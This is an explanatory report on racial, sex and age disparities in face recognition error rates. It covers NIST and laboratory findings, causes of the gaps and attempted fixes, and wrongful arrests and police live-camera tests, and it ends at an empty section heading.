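### What NIST has found since 2019

NIST's evidence covers far more algorithms. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) used photos from 24 countries in seven regions. NIST chose countries with little long-distance immigration so that country of birth could roughly stand in for ethnicity. In a later summary, NIST describes the differences in false matches as massive, even in posed photos. The differences in false non-matches were small for such photos. Women had higher rates of both errors, and according to an annex to the report, women over 65 often had the highest false match rates.

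A false match rate that is low enough for a phone, which compares its owner's face with one stored template, can be too high for a database search. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1 per cent for Black women, ten times the rate for white men, and points out that 0.1 per cent is still very low. But in a search against 1,000 people of their own race and sex, a white man would have about a 10 per cent chance of a false positive and a Black woman about 63 per cent, if the comparisons are independent.

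NIST publishes a running table of demographic results for one-to-one comparison, setting each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000 and then measuring the rate separately for 50 groups defined by region of birth, age band and sex. Both people in each pair come from the same group, which makes the test harder than comparing random strangers. In one example from NIST's 2025 guide, an Innovatrics algorithm at such a threshold falsely matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 pairs of young Kenyan women and one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. The highest rate is more than 200 times the lowest. Among men aged 20 to 35, the same algorithm's rate was about one in 3,700 for South Asia and one in 1,550 for West Africa (Grother 2026, *Face Recognition*), so age and sex can't explain all of the variation.

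Some algorithms have far more even error rates across groups than others. NIST tested database searches on 727,975 border photos of about 350,000 people. East Asian women had about 200 times as many false positives as East European women with one algorithm, while with another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. Part of the 200-fold gap arose because the collection included 3.4 times as many East Asian as East European women, but adjusting for this still leaves a gap of about 60-fold.

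NIST credits some developers with addressing these differences since 2019, but it still finds that error rates for leading algorithms generally differ between groups, with much larger gaps in false positives than in false negatives. Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (September 2026) that the disparities persisted even as the ranking of the best algorithms changed.

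### A threshold for each group

If pairs of strangers score higher in group B than in group A, a higher threshold for group B can equalise false positives but make false negatives unequal. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.65 for group B produces the same false match rate as 0.60 for group A, 0.13 per cent. If same-person scores average 0.85 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.08, these thresholds reject 0.09 per cent of genuine matches in group A and 0.62 per cent in group B.

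The Cognitec results show how this might work with real scores. Suppose the police gave each group the loosest of the five tested thresholds that kept its false positive rate under 2 per cent. The last column shows the results of using 0.85 for everybody instead.

| | Own threshold | False positives | Right person returned | Right person returned at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.85 | 1.2% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
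| Black men | 0.80 | 0.4% | 98.9% | 95.3% |
| Asian women | 0.85 | 0.0% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Asian men | 0.85 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| White women | 0.80 | 0.1% | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| White men | 0.75 | 1.6% | 99.3% | 97.0% |

Separate thresholds for each group would greatly reduce false positives among Black women compared with a threshold of 0.80 for everybody, but so would raising the shared threshold to 0.85. Compared with 0.85 for everybody, separate thresholds would raise the rate of correct matches by 2 to 4 percentage points among white people and Black men. They would bring no further benefit to Black women or Asian people, who had the most false positives to begin with.

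A separate threshold also could not give Black women the rates that white men have at 0.80, where the software makes no false positives and finds 98.8 per cent of correct matches. At 0.85 or below, Black women have a false positive rate of at least 1.2 per cent, and at 0.85 or above the software finds at most 98.0 per cent of their correct matches. These differences are small for a sample of 60 women, but the same limit applies to any algorithm whose score distributions for matching and non-matching pairs overlap more in one group than in another. Only separating those scores better can remove the disadvantage.

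To apply the right threshold, the system also has to know which group the person in the probe belongs to. NIST says systems use a single threshold because they usually cannot adjust to the person in the photo. A developer could add a classifier for race and sex, but its mistakes would cause matching mistakes. If it labelled a Black woman as a Black man, the system would search for her at a threshold of 0.80 instead of 0.85, and her risk of a false positive would rise from 1.2 to 9.9 per cent.

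If each group had its own threshold, some people would have no correct one. Of the 401 people in the laboratory's test, 24 described their ethnicity as mixed or other, and the laboratory gives no separate error rates for them. It recorded gender only as female or male. A police operator could type in a group by hand, and a passport gate could read the sex and nationality on the document, but neither method would help people whom the categories don't fit. A police force would also have to defend a rule that openly applies a looser standard to some races than to others.

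NIST advises finding the group with the highest false positive rate and setting everyone's threshold to suit that group. This requires group labels during testing but not when the system is in use, and it causes the missed matches shown in the table's last column. It protects only groups that the testers included; a threshold that suits young Black women in London may be too loose for Nigerian women over 65. Some developers instead adjust each score according to how the probe scores against the rest of the database, and NIST finds that some search algorithms keep false alarm rates more stable across groups. This adjustment needs no racial labels, but each score then depends on who else is in the database, so an operator who adds or removes many people would need to retest the threshold.

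## What causes the gaps: training data, skin, hair and image quality

In experiments that change one factor at a time, unbalanced training data explains only part of the gaps in false positives and false negatives, though people often blame it for both. The experiments also suggest that the two errors have largely different causes.

### How training spreads faces apart

A recognition network learns by reducing its loss, a number that is high when it confuses the people in its training photos. Most current networks use a margin-based loss. In ArcFace, a widely used one, each person in the training set has a centre, which is a direction in the space of embeddings. Let θ_y be the angle between a photo's embedding and the centre of the person it shows, and θ_c the angle to another person's centre. The loss for that photo is

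L = −log [ A / (A + Σ e^(s cos θ_c)) ], with A = e^(s cos(θ_y + m))

where the sum runs over everyone else in the training set, s is a scaling constant and m is the margin. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, set m to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. A photo 40 degrees from its own centre then counts as though it were 69 degrees away, so the loss stays high unless every other centre is further off than that. Training therefore pulls each person's photos together and pushes different people apart.

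Training teaches the network to separate only the people in the training set. If few of them belong to group B, the network has few examples from which to learn the features that distinguish the group's members, and it may place new faces from group B too close together.

*DenseFace* (Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues, 2026) measured this crowding in 54,000 people, drawn in equal numbers from four racial categories and both sexes. It averaged each person's embeddings and calculated how tightly the 128 nearest people clustered around a given face. The clusters were denser around women and non-white people than around white men. With the threshold set so that one in 1,000 pairs of white strangers matched, four publicly available networks falsely matched pairs labelled African 6.7 to 8.8 times as often, Asian pairs 4.8 to 7.7 times and Indian pairs 5.4 to 6.0 times. The labels come from Racial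 Faces in the Wild (RFW), a standard test set.

The false matches arise because the faces are crowded together, but the crowding could come from too few training examples or from faces that really do look more alike.

### Balancing the training data

Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, trained 42 networks using two datasets, three loss functions and seven mixes of men and women. The table gives one series of results, which *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reproduces. All the networks in this series were trained on the same number of people. Each figure is the percentage of same-person pairs of mugshot-style photos that a network accepted as matches at a false match rate of one in 100,000.

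| Women in training data | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 90.9 | 98.6 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| White women | 97.7 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 96.5 | 94.9 |
| Black men | 94.8 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Black women | 98.4 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 98.6 | 97.9 |

The mix clearly matters, since white women did worst when the network had seen only men. But equal numbers still left white women 1.8 percentage points behind white men, and Black women 1.3 points behind Black men. The gap was smallest with 75 per cent women, partly because men's results got worse. (The researchers' abstract states that a mostly male set minimises the gap, which contradicts these figures and their own later summary.)

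The benefit of balancing also depends on the loss function. With an older loss and the smaller dataset, removing men until there were equal numbers of men and women raised the acceptance rate for Black women from 70 to 85 per cent. With a margin-based loss and the larger dataset, balancing lowered the rate from 99.7 to 99.6 per cent, presumably because the network had fewer photos to learn from.

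Results for race are similar. *Exploring Racial Bias within Face Recognition via per-subject Adversarially-Enabled Data Augmentation* (2020) used training data with equal numbers by race and sex and still found gaps in performance. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) found less bias after training on African faces alone than on a balanced set.

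Linghu and colleagues measured how much inequality in error rates remains after balancing the training data. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every group has the same error rate and 1 when a single group has all the errors. On a test set called Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), the coefficient for false matches fell from 0.82 with training data that roughly followed the world's population to 0.44 with equal numbers from four ethnic groups. The coefficient for false non-matches rose from 0.13 to 0.20. The unbalanced training set was also about 50 per cent larger, so ethnic mix was not the only difference between the two sets.

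Some studies make unbalanced training data look harmless because they give each group its own best threshold before comparing accuracy. Among the networks that Bultygov and colleagues compared this way, the one with the most even accuracy was trained on a large unbalanced dataset. Its accuracy varied between groups by a standard deviation of only 0.34 percentage points, but at a shared threshold it falsely matched African pairs 6.7 times as often as white pairs.

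### Where developers work and what they build

In NIST's 2019 test, most algorithms produced more false positives for East Asian faces than for European ones, but several algorithms developed in China produced fewer. The most likely reason is that the Chinese developers trained on more East Asian faces. The test can't confirm this, because the developers' methods also differed in other ways and NIST did not know what data they had used.

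The effect of network design has been easier to isolate. Linghu and colleagues trained a 50-layer and a 100-layer network on the same data with the same loss. The deeper network found more genuine matches, but its false matches on BFW were less evenly distributed across groups, with a Gini coefficient of 0.64 instead of 0.44. In *DenseFace*, doubling the depth changed the ratios between groups very little, and not always in the same direction. Design can evidently affect the gap, but no general rule has emerged. Developers can't assume that a more accurate network is fairer.

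### Hair and makeup

Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, found that a threshold giving men one false match in 100,000 gave women about one in 10,000, even in posed photos. They tested several suspected causes by discarding photos and measuring how well the scores still separated. Their measure was

d′ = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2)

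where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of same-person scores, and μ₂ and σ₂ those of different-person scores. A higher d′ means fewer errors. For white people in mugshot-style photos, it was 9.6 for men and 8.3 for women, a gap of 1.4. Keeping only photos with the forehead visible left the gap almost unchanged at 1.3. Keeping only neutral expressions cut it to 1.0, and excluding women's photos with makeup cut it to 0.9. Without makeup, women's same-person scores rose, but so did their different-person scores, so false negatives improved while false positives got worse.

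Albiero and Bowyer (2020), in *Is Face Recognition Sexist?*, used software to mark every pixel as face or not face. Women's photos showed less face, mainly because hair covered the ears and the sides of the cheeks. The forehead was too small an area to examine. The researchers blacked out the areas where fewer than a tenth of women's photos showed any face, and did this in both men's and women's photos. They then paired each woman's photo with the man's photo whose visible area overlapped with it most. This left 4,730 photos of white women and 12,383 of Black women, with equal numbers of photos of men.

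With the visible face equalised, women's same-person scores were as good as men's or slightly better, although only 27 per cent of the people in the network's training data were women. Women's different-person scores were still worse. Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, repeated the test with a commercial algorithm and a network trained on equal numbers of men and women, and found the same pattern in the mugshots. In web photos of Asian celebrities, equalising the visible face narrowed the gap in false negatives but didn't close it, and equalising makeup as well narrowed it further.

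This is good evidence that hair causes many of women's extra false negatives. Women's errors may not have fallen, though, because the procedure also hid parts of men's faces and selected men whose faces were less visible. It also doesn't fully separate hair from face shape, because pairing photos by visible area favours men whose faces have outlines like women's.

### Skin tone and lighting

To separate the effect of dark skin on matching errors from the effect of underexposure, researchers need photos in which everyone is well lit. MORPH, the mugshot-style collection used in the hair experiments, comes close because its photos have controlled lighting and a grey background.

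In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) calculated d′, a measure of how well similarity scores separate genuine pairs from strangers, for about 26,000 people. With an ArcFace network, d′ was 9.9 for Black men, 9.2 for white men, and 8.4 for both Black and white women. If they had been given their own threshold, Black men would have had the lowest error rates, which is hard to explain if dark skin hides the features that identify a person. At a shared threshold, they still had more false matches than white men because their scores were higher for both strangers and genuine pairs.

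This weakens the claim that skin tone directly causes false matches, at least in controlled light, because the problem for Black men was where their scores fell on the scale, not a lack of detail. But MORPH records race rather than skin tone, which varies widely among people of one race, so a proper test would measure the skin itself, as Cook and colleagues did for detectors.

*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) varies the lighting more directly. The researchers generated artificial faces and altered their brightness, contrast, blur, pose and resolution, so the same face appeared in good and bad versions. False negatives rose most with blur and low resolution. Error rates were consistently higher for women and Black people, and highest for Black women. The race classifier that labelled the faces and the image generator that made them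 could each have introduced bias.

### Blur and low resolution

Bhatta and colleagues tested what a poor surveillance still does to a database search by degrading the probes and leaving the database photos sharp. The person in each probe was always in the database, and the researchers counted an error whenever a stranger ranked first. (The paper calls this rate FPIR, but it is not the FPIR used so far.)

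Searches with sharp probe images produced very few errors. Blur steadily lowered the right person's score but hardly changed strangers' scores, so some strangers eventually scored higher. At the strongest blur, more than 1 per cent of searches for women ranked a stranger first. When the researchers shrank the probes to 28 by 28 pixels, more than 10 per cent did. The gap between women and men was much larger than the gap between Black and white people of the same sex.

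The four groups differed in size, so the researchers repeated their comparison of sharp photos using 2,797 people from each group and one database photo per person. The groups stayed in the same order. Unequal group sizes can reverse a gap, however. In *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021), women had more false matches than men when the database was balanced, but men were at a disadvantage when it contained mostly men.

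In the experiment with artificial faces, false positives were most common near the original image quality, which seems to contradict Bhatta and colleagues. This may be because a blurred face scores low against everyone, so a threshold screens it out. Police searches usually have no threshold, so poor stills are more dangerous in those searches.

Heavy image compression also widens the gaps. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) compressed face photos to 1,024 bytes using several image formats. The groups that were hardest to recognise before compression stayed the hardest, but the gaps grew slightly with newer formats such as WebP, moderately with JPEG and severely with JPEG 2000. The extra errors with JPEG 2000 were mainly failures to match people with their own photos.

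The best algorithms can now handle much worse photos than the three free algorithms that Bhatta and colleagues used. Grother (2026) demonstrates this with a 2004 portrait placed among those of 12 million other people. Searches using photos of the same person in shadow, or with the head turned 90 degrees, still ranked the portrait first with a high score. This example involves only one person, so it can't show how accuracy differs between groups. The programme of CVF's *5th Workshop on Image/Video/Audio Quality Assessment in Computer Vision* (2026) lists a newer paper by Pangelinan, King and Bowyer, whose title reports that accuracy falls and disparities grow when probe and database photos are both poor.

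Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* that training on poor-quality images raised average accuracy but did not consistently narrow the gap between racial groups.

### What newer methods achieve

Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* that equal numbers from each ethnic group do not truly balance a training set, because people with the same ethnic label differ in how strongly they resemble the rest of their group. They replaced the labels with continuous scores from a classifier. Keeping only the highest-scoring half of the African training group gave 92.8 per cent accuracy on African faces, compared with 89.9 per cent for the lowest-scoring half.

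They got the most balanced results by repeatedly removing the person with the lowest score from whichever group had the lowest average. Dropping 3,500 of 28,000 people cut the standard deviation of accuracy between groups from 1.39 to 0.97 points, with no loss of average accuracy. Removing half the people raised the standard deviation to 1.60 points and lowered average accuracy to 93.0 per cent. The comparison uses the per-group accuracies that Linghu and colleagues warn against, so it doesn't show what happens at a shared threshold. The method also discards people who fit the four categories poorly, such as some people of mixed ancestry, and the test has no category that would reveal a loss of accuracy for them.

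Linghu and colleagues instead changed the loss. ArcFace compares each training photo with a central point representing each other person, but a matcher in use compares photos with each other, and its false matches come from the few most similar pairs of different people. Their contrastive loss also compares each training photo directly with the ten most similar strangers from the same ethnic group and pushes the photo away from them. It needs ethnic labels only during training.

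On RFW with the smaller network, this reduced the Gini coefficient for false matches from 0.64 to 0.58. That result is fragile because the paper's RFW coefficients all lie very close to odd multiples of 1/33, as they would if 11 false matches were divided among four groups. If that is what happened, the whole improvement is one false match moving from one group to another. The evidence from VGGFace2, a test set on which the researchers compared every photo with every other, is firmer and shows a smaller gain.

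Bultygov and colleagues change how the match score is calculated without changing the network. Two embeddings in a crowded region must be closer together to get the same score as two in a sparse region. The system doesn't need a racial label for the person in the photo, though the researchers used race and gender classifiers to assemble the balanced reference set. *TEMPER* (2026) instead removes information about sex and ethnicity from the embeddings.

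| Method | Measure of inequality | Before | After | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous labels | Standard deviation of accuracy between groups | 1.39 | 0.97 | 94.8% before and after |
| Contrastive loss (VGGFace2, deeper network) | Gini coefficient, false matches | 0.87 | 0.80 | 87.9% before, 88.0% after |
| Density-adjusted score (RFW) | African false match rate ÷ white rate | 6.7 | 1.7 | 99.6% before and after |
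| *TEMPER* | Gini coefficient, false matches by ethnicity | 0.41 | 0.12 | Worse |

The density adjustment has the largest effect, with no apparent drawback, but its results depend heavily on how many neighbours the system uses. With one network, African pairs had 0.03 times the white false match rate with 10 neighbours, 0.91 times with 128 and 4.9 times with 1,024. The researchers chose 128 after seeing results on RFW. On a second test set, two of three networks still had 2.4 and 3.1 times as many false matches for Asian pairs. A buyer would have to check the setting on its own photos.

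Other methods reduce accuracy more. In tests by Linghu and colleagues, MixFairFace, an earlier retraining method, lowered the Gini coefficient on BFW from 0.64 to 0.50, but the share of genuine matches it found on another benchmark fell from 92 to 81 per cent. Every method in the *TEMPER* comparison that made false matches more even across ethnic groups also raised the overall error rate.

### Does biology explain the sex gap?

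Hair and makeup account for much of women's higher false negative rate, but not their higher false positive rate. Albiero and Bowyer attribute the false positives to biology, arguing that women's faces vary less than men's, so two women look more alike than two men do.

They tested this by counting the basic image patterns, or eigenfaces, needed to reproduce 95 per cent of the variation in a set of photos. In MORPH, photos of white women needed 187 and those of white men 222, while photos of Black women needed 229 and those of Black men 287. In a smaller set of mostly young people, women's photos needed slightly more than men's, 82 to 80. The researchers also selected men whose faces a few patterns could reproduce well. These men's different-person scores moved closer to women's in two of the three sets, but the experiment failed with Black men and women.

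These results show that women's photos varied less in most of the samples, but not that bone structure is the reason. Men's photos also vary because some men have beards or moustaches, and Albiero and colleagues left the effect of facial hair to later research. Their 2021 paper cites measurements in which women's faces average 172.5 mm in height and men's 187.5 mm. These averages don't show that women's faces vary less, and the software rescales every face before comparing it. The paper also reports that women's embeddings form clusters at shorter distances than men's. Because the network produced those embeddings, this largely restates the finding that it gives women higher scores. The researchers describe the link to face shape as speculation.

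The opposing view is that two faces are only ever similar by some set of features, and that developers and their data determine which features count. The small crop that networks work from, for instance, often loses moles and scars. Several results support this view:

- On the Asian celebrity photos, the network trained on equal numbers of men and women gave women slightly *fewer* false matches than men.
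- In the British tests, Cognitec's software had about 25 times as many false positives for Black women as for Black men. Idemia's had about five times as many with the same faces and a similar overall rate.
- *TEMPER* cut the Gini coefficient for false matches by sex from 0.18 to 0.02 on one benchmark, at a loose threshold and with some loss of accuracy.

If anatomy determined the size of the gap, the gap could not change this much while the faces stayed the same. Albiero and Bowyer also claim, more narrowly, that an algorithm that takes no account of sex will probably give pairs of women higher scores. This may well be true of the features that most networks now use. Researchers could find out how much anatomy contributes by scanning women's and men's faces in three dimensions, scaling them to the same size, and checking whether the remaining differences in shape predict false matches across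 many algorithms.

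## How a wrong match becomes an accusation

A false match harms people only when someone acts on it. In a US criminal investigation, an analyst, a detective, a witness and a judge may all handle the match before an arrest, and each has a chance to catch the mistake.

### From a still to a warrant

The investigation typically starts with a still from a security camera, which an analyst searches against mugshots or driving-licence photos. These searches usually have no minimum similarity score, so someone ranks first whether or not they are guilty. The analyst picks a candidate and passes the name to a detective as an "investigative lead". The detective puts the candidate's photo in a line-up, usually with five "fillers" (photos of people known to be innocent), and shows it to a witness. If the witness picks the candidate, the detective asks a judge for an arrest warrant, which requires probable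 cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the candidate committed the crime.

The analyst's job is hard even for specialists. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments. In one, professional examiners compared a face with the eight most similar photos from more than a million passport photos and found the right one about 70 per cent of the time. In another, examiners given longer candidate lists chose more wrong people and found fewer right ones. In a third, more accurate software made the task harder because its wrong candidates looked more like the right one. Before police in Michigan wrongly arrested Robert Williams for theft, the software returned 243 candidates and the examiner chose the ninth.

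### What the witness adds

A line-up is a useful test when the suspicion rests on something other than looks, such as a fingerprint or a tip-off. An innocent suspect then has no particular reason to resemble the culprit, so a witness who picks him provides new information. A face search selects the suspect because he resembles the culprit, so a witness who picks him is repeating the software's comparison from memory instead of from a still image.

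A witness's identification can be much weaker evidence when police found the suspect through a face recognition search rather than a tip-off, because the search selects people who look like the culprit. Suppose, for illustration, that a witness picks a guilty suspect 60 per cent of the time and an innocent suspect found through a tip-off 10 per cent of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by six, raising a 20 per cent chance of guilt to 60 per cent. If a search found the innocent suspect, and his resemblance to the culprit raises the chance of a mistaken pick to 50 per cent, a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.2, raising a 20 per cent chance of guilt to 23 per cent. The witness can still add evidence if she remembers a detail that the image used in the search doesn't show, such as a scar.

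Argueta and colleagues used mugshots of Black men to test how the size of a face database affects mistakes in line-ups. Participants studied photos of a culprit and later saw line-ups containing either him or the most similar stranger from a database of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. The other five faces stayed the same. The larger the database, the more likely participants were to pick the innocent stranger, and the more confident they were in the mistake. The experiment used only eight culprits, and participants saw them in clear photos rather than during a crime, so the effect on real witnesses may be larger or smaller. But US police search databases of tens of millions of images or more, which should contain much closer lookalikes.

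The American Psychological Association recommends that police have evidence against a person before putting them in a line-up. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 requires evidence beyond the face search.

### Four arrests

Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023 over a carjacking. A face recognition search using a frame of surveillance video had returned an old booking photo of her. Police then put an old driving-licence photo of her in the line-up, although a newer one existed, and the victim picked it. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, which the victim's description hadn't mentioned. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Woodruff was held for 11 hours, and the case against her was later dropped.

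In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, at gunpoint in Tennessee while she babysat four young children. Police accused her of bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. She spent nearly six months in jail and lost her home because she couldn't pay her bills. In September 2026 she sued the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

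Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit accuses a detective in Florence, Kentucky, of arresting him for cheque fraud in 2024 solely because of a face match, with no line-up or other check, although department policy treats matches only as leads. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)). The judge also denied the detective immunity at this stage.

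Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, suspected Robert Dillon of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away, but they used a facial recognition match to discount his alibi, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026), which calls him Richard. He has since been cleared and is suing. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, faults police there for treating candidate matches as probable cause instead of leads that need independent investigation.

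### Why the counts differ, and why none gives a rate

Published totals of US wrongful arrests cover different dates and use different definitions. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, from May 2025, cites the Innocence Project's count of at least seven confirmed misidentifications, six of them of Black people. The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented arrests by March 2026, mostly of Black people, and CBS News reported "over a dozen" in June 2026. Argueta and colleagues name nine people whom witnesses wrongly picked from line-ups, including Woodruff and Dillon but not Osorio or Lipps, who is white. Adding those two brings the total to 11, so CBS's figure is plausible. None of the higher counts comes with a full breakdown by race.

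These totals can't show how often searches lead to wrongful arrests. A case enters the count only if the arrested person can show that the arrest was a mistake, learns that software was involved, and tells someone who publishes it. People who plead guilty to avoid a trial, or whom police release after a few hours, may never do all three. A rate also needs a denominator. New York police alone made 2,878 arrests from face searches in their first five years of using them, but nobody has checked how many of those were mistakes.

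The fact that six out of seven victims were Black does not measure the software's racial bias. If four-fifths of police searches were for Black suspects, an algorithm with identical error rates for every group would produce a proportion of Black victims close to six out of seven. The disparity would still be real, but it would be caused by whom the police search for.

Britain's count shows that a low number of reported wrongful arrests can mean little. As of November 2025, police forces had reported none from searches of the national database. A few months later, journalists revealed that police had arrested a man for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after software confused him with another person of South Asian heritage (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*).

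### Can a human reviewer catch the mistake?

Police forces often defend face searches by saying that a person checks every result. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested such checks with 801 untrained volunteers. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs of good-quality photos on a seven-point scale, from certain that the people were different to certain that they were the same. Three pairs showed the same person. The other nine showed two people whom a commercial algorithm had wrongly matched, at thresholds ranging from fairly loose (one false match in 1,000 comparisons) to very strict (one in a million).

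The volunteers caught some of the false matches, but they caught fewer at the stricter thresholds, and their success varied with the algorithm. The researchers had chosen the most similar pairs in each range, so typical errors may be easier to spot, but police often work from much worse images.

A human check adds less protection after a strict threshold, because the few false matches that pass the threshold are the ones most likely to fool a person too. The strict threshold can still help. If it cuts false matches from ten to one, but the share that reviewers catch falls from 70 to 40 per cent, the number they miss falls from 3 to 0.6 on average.

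People also tend to find faces of other races harder to tell apart. The Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are* summarises a study of 4,000 people in which accuracy depended on the viewer's race, the race of the face and the viewer's natural skill. A white officer may therefore struggle to catch a false match between two Black women, the kind of error some algorithms make most often. The study also found that people and algorithms usually agree on which faces are similar, and that skilled recognisers agree with the algorithms even more, which is another reason to doubt that a reviewer's opinion is independent.

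The volunteers in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues could not defer to the algorithm because, unlike working officers, they did not know what it had decided. The paper also reviews earlier research, which found that reviewers sometimes overrule correct matches and let false ones through, especially when images are poor, and that people misjudge how capable the software is. This doesn't establish how often officers defer, though Dillon's account of how police treated his alibi is consistent with deference. The Federation of American Scientists also describes cases in which officers passed their confidence on to witnesses through suggestive remarks that prompted the witnesses to confirm a match.

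### Live cameras and longer watchlists

When a live camera's false positive rate is small, it grows roughly in proportion to the length of the watchlist:

FPIR(c × N, T) ≈ c × FPIR(N, T)

where N is the number of images on the list, T is the threshold and c is how many times longer the list becomes.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) relies on this rule. It tests the software that Essex Police use, at the force's threshold of 55. The laboratory used 2022 footage of the 401 volunteers from its Cognitec test walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff. It compared their faces with about 180,000 custody images of other people. Nearly 4,000 passes produced seven false alerts, or about one in 570. The other rates in the table come from dividing that rate by 10 and by 100.

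| Images on watchlist | False positive rate | False alerts per 25,000 faces |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 1 in 570 | 44 |
| 18,000 | 1 in 5,700 | 4.4 |
| 1,800 | 1 in 57,000 | 0.4 |

Essex Police conflates two of these rates on its public information page. It gives the likelihood of a false alert as under 0.2 per cent and equates this with fewer than one in 57,000 faces, but the first figure is for the longest watchlist and the second is for a watchlist one hundredth as long.

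All seven false alerts came from three people: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The rates for each group imply that the woman set off five of them in her ten walks. Someone who resembles a person on the list may be stopped repeatedly, which an average rate doesn't show.

At this threshold, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups and judged the software equitable. But the errors came from only three people, so the test had little chance of detecting a difference. At a threshold of 50, the false positive rate against the full list was 2.7 per cent for Black women, 0.6 per cent for Black men and zero for white people, and the variation was statistically significant. A stricter threshold makes these errors rarer, but there's no sign that it removes the underlying gap.

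Whether the software meets the laboratory's definition of "equitable" also depends on the length of the list. The laboratory considers a difference between groups inconsequential if every group's rate stays below one in 1,000. At a threshold of 50, the software fails this standard with 18,000 images on the list and passes with 1,800, although Black women would have about five times the average rate in both cases.

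Essex Police have recorded fewer false alerts than the laboratory test would predict. Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, reports four false alerts in 2,586,230 faces, with watchlists averaging about 2,000 images, while the laboratory rate implies about 50. Essex is mostly white, which may explain part of the difference, because white volunteers in the test caused no false alerts at this threshold. The force's count also leaves out any false alerts that staff did not recognise as false.

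Essex Police attribute all four false alerts to poor watchlist images, and the software now rejects small images. That explanation doesn't fit the last case well. The picture was a side view of a missing child, and its file was more than twice the recommended size. The false match scored 75, while the laboratory recorded no false alerts above 61.

### Why two tests of the same software disagreed

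In February 2025, University of Cambridge researchers ran their own test for Essex Police, sending 188 actors past working camera vans in Chelmsford, and got very different results at the same threshold.

| | National Physical Laboratory | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 401 | 188 |
| People on the list whom the software found | 89% | 51% |
| Black people's lead over white people | 3 points, not significant | About 10 points, significant |

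The Cambridge find rate comes from Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, and the ten-point lead from Jennings.

Conditions probably explain much of the difference in find rates. The laboratory used footage from bright summer days and watchlist photos taken on the same day, and its volunteers were told not to look down at their phones. Even so, the find rate ranged from 84 to 93 per cent across deployments, slightly more than it varied between demographic groups. More Black volunteers attended on the best day, which may account for some of their lead in that test.

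The two racial gaps may also be closer than they look. If scores follow a bell curve, raising one group's scores by a quarter of a standard deviation adds about 10 percentage points to its find rate when half the group already scores above the threshold, but only about 4 points when 89 per cent do. Both tests could therefore have measured roughly the same advantage, which was easier to detect in Chelmsford because the software was missing so many people.

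The accounts of false matches also conflict. Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people the software misidentified in the Cambridge study were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. The researchers called this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If race made no difference, four or more of six would be Black about 4 per cent of the time. Jennings's assessment nevertheless lists "no disparity" in incorrect identifications among the study's findings. Six people are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern is consistent with the laboratory's results at looser thresholds.

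Essex Police's ethics committee advised the force not to ignore either study and to ask both teams why the studies differed, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). The force had stopped using the cameras in August 2025 and resumed in April 2026 at the same threshold, after its supplier adjusted the algorithm. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* repeats a company announcement that the software then scanned 353,000 faces without a false match.

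### Is it unfair to be found more often?

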